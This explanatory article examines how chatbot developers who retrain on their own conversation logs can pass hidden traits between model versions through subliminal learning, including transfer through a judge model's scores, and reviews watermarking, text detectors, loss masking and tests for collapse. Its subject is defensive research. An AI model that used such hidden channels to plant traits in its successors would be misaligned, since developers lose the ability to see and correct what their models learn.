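Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. The student, a copy of the teacher, can predict those numbers better if training shifts its activity in the same direction. That shift also makes cats a more likely answer, so the student acquires the preference. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher but left the instruction in place, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

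This also explains why the trait usually passes only between models with a common origin. Different models use different directions to represent cats. When Blank and colleagues pushed OLMo along its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers generated by a Qwen teacher with that trait.

### Does this apply to successive versions of a product?

A company may build several successive versions of a chatbot on one pretrained model, so the answers in each version's log come from a model closely related to the next version. If subliminal learning works under those conditions, deleting every answer that mentions a goblin might not remove the habit, since the remaining answers could still carry the underlying shift. If the company pretrains a new model from scratch, that model can still learn the habit from answers that mention goblins, but subliminal learning should mostly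 stop.

The versions don't have to be identical. Blank and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one of which does extended reasoning. Steering either version along its own direction for a trait helped it predict text the other had written while showing that trait. They measured only prediction and didn't train either version on the other's text.

A common origin may not be necessary either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects. A product's log covers a far broader range than number sequences do.

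The training method may also make the effect less likely in a real product. Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small additions to them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that the effect disappears when training changes all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank methods such as LoRA. A large company may well train all the weights of its main models. However, Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so LoRA may not be the whole explanation.

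The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. Qwen then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to preference questions under the same prompt, but in only 13.0% with no system prompt, close to the reported baseline of 8.9%. A company that keeps the same system prompt between versions would be more exposed to this effect than one that rewrites it.

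In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to the tokens where teachers with different traits would make different choices. These were about 5% to 18% of all tokens, and masking them during training mostly removed the transfer. They also found that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers usually suppressed it. Product logs contain millions of differently worded requests, and often answers from several model versions. This variety may remove much of the hidden signal.

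Later studies have found the effect in more kinds of behaviour, though it is often small. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, seven of eight students picked up a preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, by amounts ranging from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a teacher's unrelated text, but no student did as well as its teacher. If that pattern holds, a trait that passes only by this route should fade over several generations unless a reward or users' choices strengthen it again.

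The student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour and found that students sometimes shifted more towards a similar colour than towards the teacher's. Removing a known quirk from a product could therefore leave a related one in its successor.

Discarding an old model's answers may not remove its quirks if it still grades the new model's answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), student models trained only on their own answers, each scored by a judge model. The judge's hidden trait reached the student in 17 of the 46 set-ups that passed the researchers' validity check. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the difference between the scores given by a judge with the trait and a judge without it.

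## Whether developers can detect and limit the effect

Developers can mostly look up which model wrote each answer in their conversation logs, because the chatbot's own system sent the answer and can record the model version. They can therefore mask, count or delete an earlier model's turns without the guesswork needed to detect model-written web pages.

But these records show who sent a piece of text, which isn't always who wrote it. Users paste in text from other chatbots, and agents open files and web pages that models wrote. In an invented session, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a booking program that confuses days with months:

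| Part of the log | Tokens | Sender in the log | Actual writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 60 | User | Programmer |
| Pasted diagnosis of the fault | 240 | User | Another company's chatbot |
| File the agent opens | 900 | Tool | An earlier version of the agent |
| Failed patch | 500 | Agent | Agent |
| Report of failing tests | 150 | Tool | Test program |
| "Our dates put the day first" and other advice | 20 | User | Programmer |
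| Working patch | 400 | Agent | Agent |
| Report of passing tests | 50 | Tool | Test program |

Models wrote 2,040 of these 2,320 tokens (88%), but only 900 are marked as model output in the log. This undercount does little harm if the developer uses the usual loss mask, because the diagnosis and the file then serve only as context. It matters more if the developer pretrains on whole transcripts or counts everything in the user's turns as fresh data.

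If a developer still had its old logs, it could search them for the pasted text and find any that was copied from its own model's answers. A project's history may also show that an agent committed a file. Neither check would identify the diagnosis, which came from another company.

### Watermarking a model's own text

Researchers at Google faced a similar problem with machine translation. They trained translation systems on pairs of web pages that appeared to be translations of each other, but free translation tools had produced many of those pages. The researchers feared that a new system would learn the mistakes of earlier versions. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues searched the pages for code from translation plug-ins. Pages with such code supplied 50.6% of the Tagalog–English text collected, 44.5% of the Hindi and 41.9%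 of the Galician, the three worst-affected languages.

Their remedy was to mark the system's own translations so that they could leave them out of later training data. The system generated 100 possible translations of each sentence, and a secret function turned each one into a string of ones and zeros. The system then favoured a good translation with an unusually large number of ones. In unmarked text, about half the digits should be ones. If a document gives x ones among n digits, the chance of getting at least that many without a watermark is

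p = Σᵢ₌ₓⁿ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to place i ones among n digits. Venugopal and colleagues treated a document as their own if p was below 5%, so they expected to reject about 5% of unmarked documents by mistake.

Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer documents. If 60% of the digits are ones, the p-value is 2.8% for a document with 100 digits but 25% for one with 20. Developers could detect a watermark of that strength in a long pasted report but would usually miss it in a pasted sentence.

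Venugopal and colleagues applied the function separately to every run of three to five words so that the watermark would survive editing. Changing one word then affected only the runs that contained it. Applying it to single words caused too many false alarms, because common words occur so often that their digits can unbalance an unmarked document. The researchers reported a high detection rate with little loss of translation quality.

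A chatbot developer could watermark the answers of every version with the same secret function and recognise old answers when users paste them back in. But the method only works when there are several equally good ways to say something, which is often not the case in code. It also can't identify text from other companies' models. And because watermarking makes some word sequences more likely than others, a model trained on watermarked answers might learn the same preference.

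### How reliable are detectors?

For unmarked text, a developer needs a detector that judges from the writing alone. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained one on human writing and the output of 27 language models. It correctly classified 94.8% of test passages from the same sources as its training data. Accuracy fell to 86.1% on four kinds of text that were not in the training data, where the machine-written examples came from GPT-4, which was not one of the 27 models.

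An accuracy of 86% can still mean many false alarms. Suppose users paste in 1,000 passages, 200 of them written by models, and the detector correctly classifies 86% of each kind. It would catch 172 of the model-written passages and miss 28, but it would also flag 112 of the 800 written by people. About 39% of the flagged passages would be human-written.

Drayson and colleagues used the detector's score to set how often each passage was sampled for training, rather than keeping or discarding it outright. If q is the estimated probability that a model wrote the passage, its weight is proportional to (1 − q)^b, with b about 7.5 for their detector. A passage with q = 0.4 gets about 21 times the weight of one with q = 0.6. They tested this over nine rounds of recycling with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, adding human text in every round. The final models had 1.5% to 26% lower perplexity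 than models trained on all the text without weighting.

*SynthSentry* assesses whole collections of documents instead of single passages. It measures the variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how similar the predictability scores from three small language models are. It then calculates how much the collection differs from a sample of text known to be written by humans.

The detector's false alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections flagged 21% of the encyclopaedic, legal and clinical ones. After recalibration on separate clean text, the rate was between 4% and 7% for every kind of text tested. However, most of these collections were made from templates, so real legal or clinical writing might give different results.

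In a separate test on single documents, a generated document scored as more suspicious than a human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. That test used only 12 documents of each kind per model, and none came from a model trained on another model's output. *SynthSentry* therefore provides evidence about detecting synthetic text, but not about detecting damage from repeated recycling. It is also poorly suited to pasted emails and other short texts because they contain too little evidence to classify individually.

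### What each control would keep

Suppose the programmer replaces 30 tokens of the working patch before saving it, and the tool records the change. The patch also contains a comment calling the fix "robust", a word this version of the agent overuses. Six possible controls would take different training targets from the session:

| Control | Training targets from the session | Written by the agent |
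|---|---|---|
| Mask all model turns | The user's messages, 320 tokens | None, though another chatbot wrote 240 |
| Keep the request and write a new answer | A new patch | None |
| Keep only edited or externally checked answers | The edited working patch, 400 tokens | 370 tokens |
| Cap each model version's share | Both patches, 900 tokens, or nothing | 900 tokens or none |
| Add a fixed set of human-written answers | Both patches, 900 tokens | 900 tokens |
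| Delete answers with known quirks | The failed patch, 500 tokens | 500 tokens |

Masking the model's turns removes everything the agent wrote from the training targets, including the patch that worked. If the user's messages become the targets instead, the next model learns to write requests, and another chatbot wrote three quarters of the examples here.

A developer can replace the old agent's answers with new ones and still keep the programmer's needs and her correction about dates. To test a new patch, the developer would have to restore the project to its earlier state, and many logs won't contain enough of the project to do that. If a newer model writes the patch, the training data will contain that model's habits instead of the old agent's.

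**Keeping only checked answers** preserves the working patch and the programmer's edits. It does little about style, because a test that checks dates will pass regardless of how the code comments are worded. It also shifts training towards tasks that a program can check and away from advice, explanation and fiction.

Limiting the share of training examples from each model version stops one model's quirks from dominating the data. But if four versions each supplied a quarter of the examples, every target would still be model-written, and versions built on the same pretrained model may share many quirks. A cap can also exclude answers from the newest and best version while admitting worse ones from earlier versions.

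**A fixed human-written set** preserves rare styles and facts that its writers included, but it goes out of date. It won't cover a programming library released next year. It can also have unexpected effects on a model's confidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* adjusted a small Qwen model's confidence to match its accuracy, then trained the model for five rounds on its own answers to trivia questions. Its average confidence ended 5 percentage points above its accuracy. When reference answers replaced half of the model's own answers in each round, its confidence ended 19 points below its accuracy. Accuracy was about 57% in both cases.

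**Filtering known quirks** can make the training data worse if the developer deletes whole answers. In this session, it would remove the working patch because of one comment and keep the failed patch. Masking only the comment would avoid that. Filtering also requires someone to notice the quirk first, as OpenAI did with goblins.

For this session, the best choice is probably to combine these controls by keeping the edited working patch, masking its comment and training on the patch alongside human-written code. Most of the patch would still be the agent's work, but it would be correct, and the human-written code would add other coding styles.

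### Skipping what the model already predicts

Another remedy, truncated cross-entropy, masks the loss based on each token's probability, so the developer doesn't need to know who wrote the text. If the model in training already gives the next token a probability above 0.9, the mask is zero and the model learns nothing from that token. Otherwise it trains as usual. *ForTIFAI*, a preprint by Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), describes the method, and Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reported on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that introduced it.

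Researchers found that a fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to its own text than to other text it hasn't seen. Skipping the most predictable tokens should therefore remove more of the influence of recycled text than of human text. It should also counteract sampling that favours common answers. For example, suppose sampling from a bell curve shrinks its variance by 10% each round. Discarding the 10% of samples closest to the average raises the variance by about 11%, which restores it, because those samples contribute almost nothing to the spread. Discarding too many each round would make the variance grow without limit.

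The researchers tested the method on Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training data, and the researchers added a batch of new human text, the same size each time. The human share of the data fell from 100% to about 17%. They then asked the models to choose between true and false continuations of passages from the original data, a test on which random guessing would score 50%.

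For facts in the oldest batch, which the models had rewritten most often, a score below 75% counted as failure. With ordinary training, Llama failed between the first and second rewriting. With truncated cross-entropy, it lasted about three rewritings, or 2.3 times as long. The preprint's conclusion gives a smaller figure, 1.7 times, without explaining the difference.

The broader results are less impressive. Before any recycling, Llama trained on Wikipedia text averaged 67.8% across three tests with the new method and 65.9% with ordinary training. After five rounds of recycling, the averages were 61.1% and 59.4%, a drop of more than six points with either method. The new method's advantage was about the same on clean data as on recycled data, which suggests that it improved training generally.

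*Temperature, Not Knowledge* independently tested truncated cross-entropy. The method kept average confidence within 2 points of accuracy, but the model retained only 83% of its entropy per round, compared with 80% in ordinary training. Training on each answer once instead of twice preserved 94%. Developers might therefore benefit more from shortening training than from changing the loss.

Truncated cross-entropy probably wouldn't stop verbal habits either. The model usually gives a word such as "goblin" a low probability where it appears, so the method keeps it as a training target.

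Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, propose nearly the opposite approach of keeping the answers the model is most confident about. They prove that this can prevent collapse under their assumptions. But in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, a model became even more overconfident when only the more confident half of its answers was kept. That result comes from a single run.

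### Measuring the effect

Standard tests can miss the early damage. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the variety of a model's predictions and its coverage of rare cases can shrink while loss, perplexity and accuracy look stable or even improve. A developer would need several more specific tests, each with its own blind spots:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
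|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions many times | Answers becoming more alike | Varied answers that are wrong or incoherent |
| Ask about rare facts | Lost knowledge | Facts not on the list, and habits of style |
| Compare word frequencies across versions | A growing verbal habit | Changes in tone or opinion that use ordinary words |
| Compare confidence with accuracy | Growing overconfidence | Less variety in open-ended answers |
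| Train two models that differ only in recycled answers | Whether recycling caused a change | Habits both models share, and slow changes |

A model's wording can become more varied even as the model gets worse. Drayson and colleagues trained GPT-2 on unfiltered samples of its own text. Over nine rounds, its score on a measure of varied wording rose from 95 to almost 100, while human text scored 89. But the text's similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. A developer who tested only for repetition would have thought the model was improving.

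Tests of rare facts need a large, fixed list of questions. If two models each get about 60% of 1,000 questions right, their scores can easily differ by three or four percentage points by chance alone. The list should also stay out of the training data, or a model could score well by memorising it while forgetting similar facts. Xie and Hu suggest tracking performance on rare subjects and the number of distinct phrases, and returning to an earlier model if declines in these pass a set threshold.

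Word counts need even larger samples. If a word appears in one answer out of 10,000, it should appear about ten times in 100,000 answers. A 175% rise, like the early one for "goblin", would increase the count to 27 or 28, which is easy to notice. In a sample of 10,000 answers, the expected count would rise from one to fewer than three, which could easily be chance. Both versions should answer the same prompts, because a change in what users ask can also change the words in a log. Developers who check every word don't have to guess the quirk in advance, but testing 50,000 words at a 1% significance level would produce about 500 false alarms.

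Developers who track only average accuracy can miss damage to a model's most confident answers. After five rounds of ordinary self-training, the model in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* answered 56.7% of questions correctly, compared with 57.3% at the start. But on the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so users who relied on its confidence would have been misled more often. Rescaling its confidence each round to restore the original average uncertainty corrected most of the overall drift without needing any correct answers, but it didn't restore the accuracy of the most confident answers.

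To show that recycling caused such changes, a developer would need the controlled comparison described earlier, in which one successor learns from logged answers and another from human-written ones. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The human-written answers would need to be as accurate as the logged ones, or the comparison would partly measure quality instead of recycling. One round may also be too short to detect the effect, since a habit that becomes 5% more common per generation would be 63% more common after ten generations but only 5% more common after one.

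### Does strict filtering waste useful data?

There is good evidence that deleting all synthetic text can hurt models more than it helps them. Drayson and colleagues compared their weighted sampling with a perfect filter, which they simulated by removing every synthetic passage. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, weighted sampling produced better models than the filter did. They concluded that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable.

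The comparison was somewhat uneven, though. The method drew one and a half times as many samples as there were passages in the whole pool, or about three training samples for every human passage, while the perfect filter left only one. Some of the improvement may have come from training on human text more often. The result still shows that a developer can do better than deleting everything a model wrote.

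Filtering too aggressively can also remove the facts it is supposed to protect. *SynthSentry* tested this on just 37 text samples, eight of which stated invented facts. A small model's recall of the facts stayed the same until the experimenters removed 75% of the samples. By then the filter had started to delete the facts, and recall fell by 25 percentage points. The synthetic text had not harmed recall to begin with, so this experiment can't show whether milder filtering helps. *SynthSentry* also warns that false alarms may fall disproportionately on non-native speakers and people who write in plain language, because a detector can mistake a limited vocabulary for machine writing.

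With logs, a developer can reduce this drawback by masking doubtful text instead of deleting it. The failed patch can remain as context while the model learns only from the working one. A developer can also vary the filtering according to how common a request is. If a strict check keeps 1% of answers, a request with 100,000 logged answers still has about 1,000 examples, but a request with only 20 has an 82% chance of losing them all. A developer could therefore filter strictly where it has plenty of examples and pay people to write answers where it has few.
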